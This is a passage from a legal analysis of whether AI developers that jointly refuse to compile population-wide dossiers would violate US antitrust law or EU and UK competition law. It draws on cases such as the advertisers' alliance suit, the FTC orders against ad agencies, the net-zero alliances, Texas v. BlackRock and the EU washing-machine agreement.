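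The benefit that helped the NCAA was commercial. The trial judge accepted that fans might lose interest if colleges paid athletes unlimited cash, and upheld limits on pay unrelated to education. She struck down most limits on education-related benefits, such as tutoring and paid internships, because the NCAA had not shown that those limits attracted viewers. Rooney and Fleming report that the NCAA's economist had not examined whether pay affected demand. The athletes' economist had, and found that recent pay increases had not reduced demand.

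Together, the cases suggest that developers should describe their concern for the people in the dossiers as a benefit to customers, which is easier for some kinds of refused work than for others.

### Harm to people outside the transaction

Suppose the customer would pay 100 for dossiers it values at 160, so the refusal leaves it 60 worse off. The dossiers would do 400 of harm to the people they describe, so an economist who counted everyone's gains and losses would favor the refusal. A judge who followed National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States would count only the customer's loss.

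Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable to developers of the most advanced AI, because the risks are catastrophic, widely spread and "borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction". Developers could add that the appeals court in MIT's case spoke favorably of benefits to society. Rooney and Fleming observe that many of the people who stood to benefit in that case were not prospective students.

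But the engineers' case also involved outsiders, since people who drive across a bridge rarely hire its designer. O'Keefe accepts this limit and says the benefits must go to consumers, so reducing risk to the public would not count. Felstead's argument also fits a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe better than it fits the dossiers, which a legislature could ban before anyone compiled them.

Some of the people in the dossiers may also be customers. If a quarter of the harm fell on the developers' own subscribers, their share would be 100, more than the buyer's loss of 60. A court might still ignore that share because the subscribers would be harmed as members of the population, whether or not they had bought anything.

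Developers should still collect evidence of the harm. Judges consider motive when they predict an agreement's effects, and records of genuine concern about privacy would help rebut a claim that the developers wanted to raise prices. To use the harm itself as a justification, the developers would need to persuade a court to distinguish or narrow the engineers' case.

Antitrust experts disagree about how much the rule of reason can take into account. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected unsigned comments on whether existing law can deal with AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One expert objected to letting agencies and courts "offset competitive harm with non-competition benefits". The expert wrote that such balancing was arguably contrary to the engineers' case and beyond the agencies' expertise, and that it could lead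 them to consider many other social goals.

Others thought the rule of reason was enough. One wrote that it could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

These experts may not disagree as much as they seem to. Someone could trust the rule of reason because they think it lets judges count safety for its own sake, though the engineers' case appears to forbid that. Another reason to trust it, which is compatible with that case, is that most worthwhile safety cooperation makes products better for customers. This second reason helps developers that refuse the dossier job very little, because their refusal mainly benefits people who are not customers.

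### Buyers who cannot judge what they are buying

O'Keefe offers a way to present safety as a benefit to customers. AI engineers know much more than their clients about whether a system is safe, just as dentists know more than patients about the quality of treatment. A joint promise not to build unsafe AI could therefore make up for what buyers don't know. O'Keefe argues that such a promise might qualify for the rule of reason if a professional body adopted it and it did not directly affect price or output.

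The argument doesn't fit the dossier job, because the customer knows what it is buying. It fits autonomous weapons better, at least if the objection is that current models are too unreliable. Suppose a model misidentifies one target in 200, but the buyer has seen only demonstrations that suggest one in 2,000. A rule against supplying the model until it passes an agreed test would protect the buyer from a bad purchase.

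A court would want the test results, proof that buyers had misjudged the risk, and evidence that warnings had not worked. The buyer's best reply is that the developers could have told it the error rate. That reply would be especially persuasive from a military with its own testing staff. The engineers' ban failed partly because it covered sophisticated clients as well as inexperienced ones, and the Indiana dentists could not defend withholding X-rays by claiming that insurers would misuse them.

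O'Keefe thinks the developers' best hope is to compare their promise to medical ethics. The American Medical Association once told doctors not to associate professionally with anyone who practiced unscientific medicine, and chiropractors sued. In 1983 an appeals court held that the doctors' concern for patients was enough to avoid the per se rule. But the association lost the retrial, partly because the judge found that it could have acted on this concern in less restrictive ways. The appeals court upheld that result in 1990.

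In a closer example, the engineers' own ethics board decided in 2015 that a computer engineer could not write software that would understate pollution from power plants. The people harmed would have been outsiders, as with the dossiers. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against an engineering ethics rule apart from the 1978 case. However, the board noted that the software might break pollution laws, and a customer seeking possibly illegal software is unlikely to sue. Five companies would also have a weaker claim to lenient treatment than a profession whose members follow a code of ethics.

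### Customers who trust AI companies more

The developers have a better argument for refusing the dossiers if they can show that taking the job would drive other customers away. Suppose the 25 that each developer loses when anyone takes the job is entirely lost sales. The five developers give up 100 in sales by refusing but keep 125 that they would otherwise have lost, so they sell 25 more in total. They could then tell the court that their agreement increased output.

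This argument also explains why the developers needed an agreement, because if one of them takes the job, the others suffer most of the resulting loss in sales. Economists call this free riding, and courts sometimes let competitors restrain it when it would otherwise ruin a product that customers want.

The developers would need sales records or surveys showing that customers bought less from AI companies in general after one of them accepted such work. The public reaction to Anthropic's refusal offers only partial support, because many customers may have switched from ChatGPT to Claude instead of giving up AI. The customer's lawyers could cite the rise in Claude's downloads to argue that competition was already rewarding refusal.

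Another problem is that the agreement would harm the dossier customer while benefiting other customers. In *Alston*, limits on athletes' pay supposedly benefited viewers, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether a benefit to one group can offset a harm to another, because neither side argued that it could not.

Even if a court accepted the trade, the customer could suggest a less restrictive way to preserve trust, such as a label for developers that refuse mass surveillance. Buyers who care could choose a labelled developer, while other developers could still take the job. The five could answer that a label would not help if the contract were secret, unless an auditor could inspect classified work.

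### Refusals that support a joint project

Courts are more willing to allow a restraint if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a lawful project and is not the main purpose of the agreement. In an English case from 1711, the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court enforced the promise because bakeries would be harder to sell without such promises. In an American case from 1898, Judge William Howard Taft used the same idea to separate acceptable restraints from price fixing.

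Suppose the five developers build a system for warning one another about stolen accounts and hackers. A developer might stop sharing warnings if a rival used them to find new customers, so each promises not to serve an account that another has flagged until it has done its own check. The promise helps keep the system working, and the system makes every developer's product safer to use.

A court would ask whether the developers planned the system for its own sake, whether it would work much worse without the promise, and whether the promise went no further than necessary. The strongest objection is that the developers could have promised only that they wouldn't use the warnings for sales. Emails showing that they had agreed on the refusal first and added the system on a lawyer's advice would weaken the defense even more.

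This defense works well for hacking but would be hard to extend to the dossiers. The customer for the dossiers has not stolen an account or broken a law, and the warning system can catch hackers whether or not anyone compiles dossiers. If the developers built a system just to detect customers who split a large order for profiles among the developers, its only purpose would be to enforce the refusal.

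The Supreme Court noted in the engineers' case that courts had upheld some marketing limits that were ancillary to protecting the public, provided they did not harm competition. Its example involved a single maker of hair products and a wholesaler, so it gives little support to an agreement between rivals. Rooney and Fleming want courts to give more weight to benefits that are hard to measure if a restraint really supports a legitimate purpose, but they concede that judges have been giving such benefits less weight.

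The developers could jointly run the label that the customer might propose as an alternative, and require anyone using it to refuse population-wide dossiers. The label would mean nothing to buyers without that requirement. Any developer could give up the label and take the job, so the customer would find it harder to argue that the five had closed the market. But the label would prevent undercutting only if losing it cost each developer more than 75.

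## How joint refusals by advertisers and financial firms were attacked

Most of the Supreme Court decisions that bear on the dossier job are several decades old, but more recent disputes show how officials and private plaintiffs treat companies that jointly decline business for ethical reasons. Officials and plaintiffs have mainly targeted advertisers that avoided offensive content and financial firms that promised to cut carbon emissions. Judges have decided very little so far, because most of the companies settled or abandoned their joint efforts.

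### The advertisers' alliance and X's lawsuit

In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group based in Belgium, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. GARM wrote shared definitions of the kinds of harmful content, including terrorism, hate speech and, later, misinformation. For each kind, it set a "floor" below which it considered content unfit for any advertising. It also described several levels of risk above the floor, and each advertiser chose how much to accept. The federation said its members accounted for about 90% of the world's advertising spending, though not all of them joined GARM.

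After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many large advertisers cut their spending there. In August 2024 the company, by then renamed X, sued the federation and companies including Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive, alleging that they had used GARM to organize an illegal boycott (Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) recounts the case). The federation closed GARM two days later, saying the allegations misrepresented GARM's purpose and had drained its resources. A committee of the House of Representatives had also been investigating GARM.

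The advertisers argue in their defense that each of them made its own decision, and some of X's own evidence supports this. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary hostile to Musk, quotes emails from GARM's head, Rob Rakowitz. He told one advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member" and suggested that another talk to Twitter and make up its own mind. The emails help the advertisers but don't settle the matter, because members that all observed the floor would have had nothing left to decide about content below it.

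Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on March 26, 2026, without deciding whether the advertisers had made an agreement. She held that X had not alleged an antitrust injury, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. X had not claimed that a rival platform was behind the boycott and hoped to raise its prices once X was gone. GARM was also not a middleman keeping X from its customers, because the advertisers themselves had organized it. In her view, X had simply lost customers who did not want to deal with it. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so X cannot file the same claim again unless it wins on appeal.

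This ruling offers developers only limited reassurance. X was a seller that lost its buyers, whereas the dossier customer is a buyer that sellers have turned away. Protecting buyers from agreements among sellers is a central purpose of antitrust law, so the dossier customer would find it much easier to show the kind of injury the law requires.

The ruling may also be overturned. X has asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to revive its claims against ten advertisers, and the Justice Department supports the appeal, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The federation is no longer involved because it and X announced a settlement on July 29, according to Holt's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026).

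The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes a brief that supports neither side. The institute argues that Boyle confused two questions. It says a court should first assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether X's losses came from the reduction in competition. The institute thinks they did, on that assumption. It takes no position on the separate question of whether the boycott actually reduced competition.

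Yun (2026), a law professor supporting X, goes further in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*. He argues that when competitors bargain as a group, they directly harm whoever they bargain with, even if none of the victim's rivals took part. He cites the cases of the engineers, the trial lawyers and the Indiana dentists, which the dossier customer would also cite.

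In November, the advertisers responded that Boyle was right and that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The appeals court has not ruled.

### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

The FTC attacked the same content standards by taking action against advertising agencies, which buy space on behalf of advertisers. It first did so when Omnicom wanted to buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. The FTC allowed the purchase on the condition that the combined company would not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. That order became final in September 2025.

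On April 15, 2026, the FTC and a group of states filed a complaint against three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and announced a settlement with them. A similar case against Havas followed. The FTC reports that the six largest agency groups are now all under such orders.

According to the complaint, the agencies worked through GARM and another trade association's bureau to set a common minimum standard for websites. MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that websites containing "so-called 'misinformation'" fell below this standard and risked losing all advertising revenue. The FTC's theory is that this harmed competition between the agencies. An agency can normally win clients by protecting their reputations better than its rivals do, or by offering access to websites its rivals avoid. If all the agencies use the same standard, clients lose that choice. PYMNTS's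 *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts* quotes a statement by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that the scheme had turned competition in ad buying "on its head".

The orders mainly forbid agreements. Havas may not agree with others on shared brand safety standards, or on advertising limits based on what the FTC calls "biased and politically motivated criteria". The FTC's summary does not make it entirely clear whether a common standard is forbidden even when its criteria are not political. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu promised not to make or enforce any agreement that restricts agencies' dealings with a publisher because of its news or its political or social commentary, according to MLex's *Three ad agencies settle with US FTC, states over alleged group boycott* (2026).

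The orders bind the agencies, not their clients, so an advertiser can still refuse to buy space on a website it dislikes. The Omnicom order also lets the agency follow an individual client's instructions, even if the client's reasons are political. Agencies have less freedom to choose where their clients' advertisements run. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reported that the April order would also stop the agencies from using exclusion lists of websites where they will not place advertisements.

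No court has found that the agencies colluded, and WPP, Publicis and Dentsu neither admitted nor denied it. A federal judge approved the Havas order, which gives it the force of law but does not establish that the allegations are true. The FTC voted 1–0 in that case, with its other commissioner recused. The agencies also had commercial reasons to settle. Omnicom, the most obvious example, needed approval for its merger.

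The FTC could obtain the April settlement less than three weeks after X lost because only private plaintiffs must prove that they suffered an antitrust injury. The FTC could therefore still bring a case against developers that defeated the dossier customer for lack of such an injury.

The FTC could adapt its theory to a shared refusal standard fairly easily. Developers compete partly through their usage policies. In 2026, for example, the Department of War turned to vendors with looser terms than Anthropic's. A common rule against dossiers would end that competition for one kind of work. The developers could reply that they were not suppressing opinions, and the political content of the advertising agencies' standards plainly mattered to the FTC. But an agreement that ends competition over a service can be unlawful whether or not it concerns speech, so this reply may be more likely to dissuade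 the FTC from suing than to succeed in court.

The FTC's investigation has gone beyond the six agencies and involved more than a dozen media and advertising groups, including trade associations and a company that rates news outlets, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026).

### Climate promises by insurers, banks and asset managers

Between December 2020 and July 2021, asset managers, banks and insurers each formed an alliance with United Nations sponsorship or support. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their investments, loans and insurance policies to net zero by 2050. Each member set its own interim targets and decided how to meet them.

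The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance most resembled a group of AI developers refusing work. Insurers are sellers, and the simplest way for them to reduce the emissions linked to their policies is to stop insuring some coal mines and oil fields, which are lawful businesses. A coal mine that no insurer will cover may be unable to operate, much as the dossier customer cannot get the work done if no developer will help.

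The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance broke up without a court ruling against it. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying insurers had little room to pursue climate goals together without material antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members questioning whether their commitments were legal. Allianz, Axa, Swiss Re and several others left within weeks. The alliance stopped requiring members to set emissions targets that summer and closed in April 2024.

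The insurers could have argued that each chose its own targets and customers. Munich Re kept its climate goals and said it would pursue them alone, which suggests it had not needed an agreement. The five AI developers could not make the same argument if they care only about money.

In October 2022 a group of state attorneys general demanded documents from six large US banks about their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. All six left between December 2024 and January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the alliance closed in October 2025. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022. BlackRock left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities a few days later.

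Financial firms also faced pressure outside antitrust law. A 2021 Texas law bars state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and Texas kept BlackRock on a blacklist until the summer of 2025 (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*). Because a state can stop doing business with a company without proving an antitrust violation, the firms' withdrawals are weak evidence that their alliances were illegal. The withdrawals more strongly suggest that a voluntary alliance can collapse when its members have more to lose by staying than by leaving.

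### *Texas v. BlackRock*

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers, in November 2024, and two more states joined in January 2025. The states allege that the three firms agreed to use their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less. The most detailed account is the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas.

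The three firms owned shares in nine coal producers, together holding between 25% and 34% of seven and smaller stakes in the other two. All three joined the asset managers' alliance in 2021, and BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses companies to reduce emissions. The states argue that a coal company can hardly reduce its emissions without mining less coal. They say the firms then followed through by voting against directors or pressing managers in private meetings, and profited as shareholders when coal became scarcer and more expensive.

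Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, which power plants burn, rose 25.5%, while the producers that the firms partly owned cut their output by 19.2%. In the southern Powder River Basin, a coal-mining region in Wyoming, the price rose 21.2%. Those producers' output there fell 18.2%, while privately held producers raised theirs by 6.1%. The states use that contrast to suggest that the publicly traded companies could have mined more too.

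The firms deny that they agreed with one another. They say they joined and left the climate groups at different times, voted differently, and publicly said they would act independently and in their clients' interests. Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+. The firms also object to measuring coal output from 2019, since the pandemic cut demand in 2020 and output grew afterwards. For example, if output was 100 in 2019, 75 in 2020 and 81 in 2022, it fell 19% over the whole period but rose 8% after 2020. BlackRock adds that demand from coal-fired power plants had been falling for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

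On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let nearly all of the claims proceed. At that stage he had to assume the states' allegations were true, so he decided only that their case was plausible. He called the existence of an agreement "a close call". The Justice Department and the FTC had filed a statement supporting the states.

Part of the ruling would help developers that make parallel public promises. Kernodle held that joining a climate group was not direct evidence of a conspiracy, because a member makes a commitment to the public and not necessarily to other members. But he counted the firms' memberships as parallel conduct, noting that BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the asset managers' alliance on the same day. He also found three plus factors: a shared moral motive, a shared economic motive, and alleged pressure on the coal companies to disclose their future output.

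The moral motive is the most worrying of these for developers, who would naturally explain their refusal by saying that dossiers are wrong. Kernodle wrote that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations", which is consistent with the engineers' case. It is less clear why a moral motive should suggest an agreement, because someone who thinks a job is wrong has a reason to refuse it on their own. Kernodle's better point was that each firm's pressure was more likely to work if the others joined in, which is also true of refusing the dossier job.

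The firms compared the climate groups to trade associations. In an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit had upheld a program that licensed manufacturers to put an association's logo on products that met its standards. Manufacturers could still sell products without the logo, and customers could still buy them. Kernodle thought the climate groups were different because they asked for commitments that threatened the whole coal industry. A label for developers that refuse to build population-wide dossiers would be more like the logo program, as long as developers without the label could still build them.

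Kernodle applied the rule of reason because investors had not previously faced a claim that they agreed to reduce output in another industry. He added that an agreement among competitors to reduce output in their own industry is unlawful per se. AI developers compete in the industry whose services they would be withholding, so they could not rely on this distinction and would have to argue instead that refusing one use does not limit output.

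The states also sued under a provision of the Clayton Act that bars buying or using shares to reduce competition. The provision exempts shares held only as an investment, but Kernodle found that the exemption would not cover the conduct the states alleged. A similar claim could not be brought over a refusal standard unless the signatories owned shares in one another or in an outsider.

Vanguard settled on February 25, 2026, for $29.5 million and denied that it had broken the law. It also made five-year promises, which the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarizes. Vanguard will not urge any company it invests in to take a particular course to cut carbon emissions. It will not try to influence a company by threatening to sell its shares, and it will not join groups that require climate commitments. These promises restrict what Vanguard does alone as well as with others.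 An AI developer that settled on similar terms might have to give up refusals it could lawfully make alone.

BlackRock and State Street, which are still fighting the case, asked Kernodle in March 2026 to throw out the claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that too many companies stand between a coal mine and a household. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska want damages on behalf of such indirect buyers (MLex, *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation*, 2026). Even if the firms win this argument, developers could not use it against the dossier customer, who would have tried to buy directly from them.

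Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the Texas attorney general election in November, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. He could narrow or drop Texas's claims after taking office, but the other states could continue without Texas.

### How a refusal standard for AI compares

The table compares these disputes with an agreement by the five developers never to compile dossiers.

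| | Advertisers in X's suit | Advertising agencies | Asset managers | Five AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | X, which sells advertising space | Publishers below the common floor | Coal producers that the firms partly owned | A customer that wants dossiers |
| Members' discretion | Each chose where to advertise, according to GARM's head | Little below the floor, according to the FTC | Each voted its own shares, according to the firms | None over the refused work |
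| Market position | Major advertisers; the size of their combined share is disputed ground | The six largest agency groups | 25% to 34% of seven of nine coal producers | Nearly every developer able to do the job |
| Harm to competition | Trial court found no adequate claim; X has appealed | Alleged, then settled | Plausible, according to the trial court, but not proved | The customer loses every capable supplier |

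GARM's members could at least say that nobody had told them where to advertise. The developers would have a harder time saying this, because a refusal standard is meant to stop every signatory from taking the job. They could copy the less binding parts of GARM's system by agreeing only on what counts as a dossier and leaving each company to decide whether to compile one. That would prevent misunderstandings, but one company could still take work that the others had refused. If each of the five independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about a third of the time. Even a shared definition carries some risk, because the FTC's orders treat common standards as a problem when competitors agree to use them.

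Market share creates a similar conflict. The asset managers held about a third of most of the coal companies, and Kernodle thought that was enough to influence them. Because of leakage, the signatories of a refusal standard would need to control nearly the whole supply of a service for it to work. An outsider that took the job would weaken the customer's claim of injury, but the customer could also cite it against the signatories as evidence that the work was feasible and profitable, just as the states cite private coal producers that mined more.

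The developers' narrower refusal puts them in a better position. The climate groups wanted an entire industry to shrink, and companies below the advertisers' floor could lose most of their income. A customer that cannot buy dossiers can still buy everything else the developers sell. The developers also would not profit from a higher price, while the asset managers allegedly profited from expensive coal. Those facts would help under the rule of reason, but the developers might have to pay for years of litigation before a judge considered them. GARM closed about nineteen months before Boyle ruled that X had no case.

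## Judging the same agreement under European and British law

If the five developers sell AI services in Europe, their agreement never to compile dossiers must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 lets firms defend agreements that a US court would condemn per se, but they must prove that affected customers end up no worse off. That is difficult when a refusal mainly protects people who aren't customers.

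*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) was the first detailed account of how this law applies to AI developers. Hua and Belfield explain that EU competition law can apply to any foreign company that has customers in the EU or otherwise affects trade there, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A promise not to profile Americans for a US agency might not affect European trade, but a promise not to profile anyone for any customer probably would.

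### The prohibition and the exemption

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between EU countries and whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. An agreement restricts competition by object when it is harmful enough by nature that the European Commission, which enforces the law, does not need to prove its effects. Fixing prices and limiting output are standard examples.

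EU law defines agreements broadly. The definition includes "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even without a binding agreement. It also includes partial and conditional agreements that companies reach while still negotiating. The public exchange between AI executives that led to *Buist v. Anthropic* might therefore be easier to challenge in Europe.

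Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

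The companies must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions for an exemption. They can seek one even if the agreement restricts competition by object, although Hua and Belfield warn that such agreements rarely qualify easily.

Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system, and companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions for exemption. Guidelines in the Official Journal of the European Union explain that an agreement that does not meet them is unlawful without any prior decision. The five developers would therefore learn whether they had judged correctly only if an authority investigated them or somebody sued.

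Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation, including technical standards, information exchanges and the promise in OpenAI's charter to assist a rival. They concluded that careful drafting should keep these from raising serious concerns. They also wrote that companies could weigh ethical or safety improvements against higher prices or lower output, which the US engineers' case does not seem to allow.

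But the improvements must reach customers, and Hua and Belfield think companies are most likely to create them by combining different skills, for example in complementary research. Developers that jointly refuse the dossier job don't combine any skills. They wanted an agreement because each of them could have done the whole job alone.

### The washing-machine agreement

The best European precedent for a joint refusal is a September 1997 agreement among members of CECED, the European association of appliance makers, to stop making or importing the least efficient washing machines. EU labels graded machines from A to G, and the makers agreed to drop classes E, F and G after 1997 and most of class D after 1999. They notified the agreement to the European Commission, which gave its reasoning in *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000). The 1999 in the title is presumably a misprint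 for 2000, because the decision cites a regulation from June 1999 and the news service Agence Europe reported the approval on February 11, 2000, in *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines*.

The first makers to sign had about 90% of the market, and later members raised this to 95%. The agreement removed 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, or 63%. Those models made up a smaller share of sales, since classes D to G accounted for only 10% to 11% of the machines sold in 1997.

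The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object. Buyers lost the choice of a cheap, inefficient machine, and makers that already specialized in efficient ones no longer had to fear that rivals would undercut them. The Commission still granted an exemption because it thought the agreement met all four conditions.

**Progress.** The new machines would do the same washing with less electricity. The Commission expected them to improve by 20% in four years, instead of the eight it would have taken at the earlier pace. By 2015, washing machines in the EU would use 7.5 terawatt-hours less electricity a year. Their total use in 1995 was 38 terawatt-hours.

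**A fair share for consumers.** Upgrading a machine from a lower class to class C cost between €6.30 and €60. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted 12 years on average. The Commission also estimated that the social benefits of lower pollution were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It wrote that these benefits would have given users a fair share even if individual buyers had gained nothing.

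To judge whether the agreement was indispensable, the Commission considered three milder alternatives. Under an industry-wide efficiency target, large retailers could have kept ordering the cheap models. Information campaigns would have achieved less because buyers don't take into account how their pollution affects others. An environmental label helps sell the best machines but doesn't take the worst off the market.

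**Remaining competition.** The makers still competed on price, brand and technical features, and companies outside the agreement could still sell inefficient machines.

Developers could use much of this reasoning. Nearly the whole industry had agreed to stop selling a lawful product because it harmed third parties. The Commission accepted that a label was not enough, and that an independent notary could collect each maker's sales figures to check progress, since competitors saw only the totals.

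The decision also suggests that competition law could apply to developers that start refusing jobs while they are still drafting a standard. The makers had felt bound by the spirit of their agreement since 1996, before they signed it, and the Commission treated their earlier conduct as an agreement or at least a concerted practice.

The main difference is that the dossier customer gets no substitute and no savings, while a buyer who could no longer get a class F washing machine could buy a class C one and save electricity. The Commission noted that the washing machine agreement did not directly reduce production, because efficient machines would replace less efficient ones.

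### The soft safe harbor for sustainability standards

In 2023 the European Commission published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on agreements that pursue sustainability. It includes a "soft safe harbor" for sustainability standards, which are unlikely to harm competition appreciably if they meet six conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
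2. Companies that don't want to join have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants may be bound to comply but remain free to apply higher standards.
4. Participants exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, and companies can adopt the standard later.
6. The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

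The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a Standard for Sustainability Guidance* (2023) called it a step change that a standard could qualify even if it bound its participants. A refusal standard would be of little use if it couldn't bind the developers that adopt it.

A rule against dossiers serves an aim that the guidelines recognize, because their definition of sustainability is broad enough to include upholding human rights, and privacy is a human right. One of their examples is a label for fruit traders that guarantees fair wages and no child labor.

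The form of the agreement is a bigger problem. The guidelines allow competitors to "phase out, withdraw, or, in some cases, replace" unsustainable products, but exclude agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned. Companies can hardly withdraw a product without producing less of it. One way to reconcile the two passages is to read the safe harbor as covering only companies that keep supplying the same market with something better, as the washing-machine makers did. A refusal to compile dossiers would then fall outside it.

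Even if the standard met the formal conditions, the five developers could not rely on the 20% limit, because leakage forces them to include nearly every capable supplier. They would instead have to argue that the standard does not raise the price or lower the quality of AI services. That is probably true for almost all their customers, but not for the dossier customer, which can't buy what it wants at any price.

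An agreement that misses the safe harbor may still be lawful, but the developers must assess it individually. Under the guidelines, if they can show that their main aim is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement restricts competition by object, the Commission must examine its effects. A system for checking compliance counts as evidence that the aim is genuine, whereas in the United States it would help a plaintiff prove the conspiracy.

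The guidelines do not protect companies that use sustainability to disguise a limit on output. They also treat direct pressure by participants on competitors to stop selling products that don't comply as a restriction by object. Developers that cut off an outsider's computing power to stop it from taking the dossier job would probably fall under that rule. So would an agreement to do no more than the law requires, the conduct behind the Commission's 2021 case against carmakers.

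An agreement can also avoid the exemption test by other, narrow routes. Companies may, for example, agree to obey a sufficiently precise prohibition in a binding international treaty that a country has signed but not fully enforced. A treaty against population-wide dossiers would suit the developers well, but a general right to privacy is probably too vague.

The EU Court of Justice has also let professional bodies restrict competition when a rule was necessary for a legitimate purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), it upheld a Dutch bar rule that kept lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. Hua and Belfield point out that the rule had a public-law character, which a private agreement among five companies lacks. In a 2023 case about a proposed football league, the court held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements that restrict competition by object.

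### Britain's guidance on green agreements

Britain has a similar prohibition in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its *Green Agreements Guidance* in October 2023 to explain how the prohibition applies to environmental agreements between competitors. The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against agreements that follow the guidance.

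A rule against dossiers falls outside the guidance, which covers agreements that aim to reduce environmental harm from economic activity or to help the transition to environmental sustainability (Mayer Brown, 2024). Protecting people's privacy does neither. The EU guidelines are more useful here because they extend to human rights.

Under the British guidance, companies must ordinarily show that an agreement's benefits to the consumers who buy the product outweigh the harm to them. For agreements that fight climate change, they may be able to count the benefits to all UK consumers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) describes this as more favorable treatment on the requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

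If the same method applied to dossiers on the British population, the developers could weigh all 400 of the harm they prevented against the customer's loss of 60. The benefit would be nearly seven times the loss, about the same ratio as in the washing-machine decision. But the guidance justifies that method only for climate change. Developers could cite it as an analogy, though the CMA might not accept it.

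### Applying the four conditions to the dossiers

| Condition | Washing machines | Refusal to compile dossiers |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The same washing with less electricity | No product becomes better, unless greater trust counts |
| Fair share | Buyers recovered the extra cost | Depends on whether other AI customers count |
| Indispensability | Milder measures would have achieved less | Strong if the work is lawful, weak if it is already illegal |
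| Remaining competition | Makers still competed on price and features | Yes for AI services, no for dossiers |

The requirement of progress is already difficult for the developers to meet. The Commission interprets it broadly, but its examples involve better products, cleaner production or more reliable supply. The developers' best argument is that customers value AI services more when the industry refuses to build dossiers. They would need "objective, concrete and verifiable" evidence of this, because the Commission does not assume benefits.

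Whether customers receive a fair share depends mostly on the market definition. Suppose again that a quarter of the harm would fall on the developers' other customers. If the market is AI services in general, those customers' gain of 100 outweighs the dossier customer's loss of 60. If the market consists only of dossiers, its one customer loses 60 and gains nothing.

Hua and Belfield explain that authorities define a market by asking which other products customers would switch to if the price rose by 5% to 10%. The dossier customer would be unlikely to accept translation software instead, which suggests a narrow market. Authorities also consider how easily suppliers could switch between products. A developer can use the same general-purpose model for dossiers and translation, so the broader definition is arguable.

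The 2023 guidelines let companies count benefits outside the market, but only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who suffer. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel meet this condition because they also breathe the cleaner air, but people who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields that benefit. The overlap is even smaller between a single agency or data broker that wants dossiers and the population whose privacy the refusal protects.

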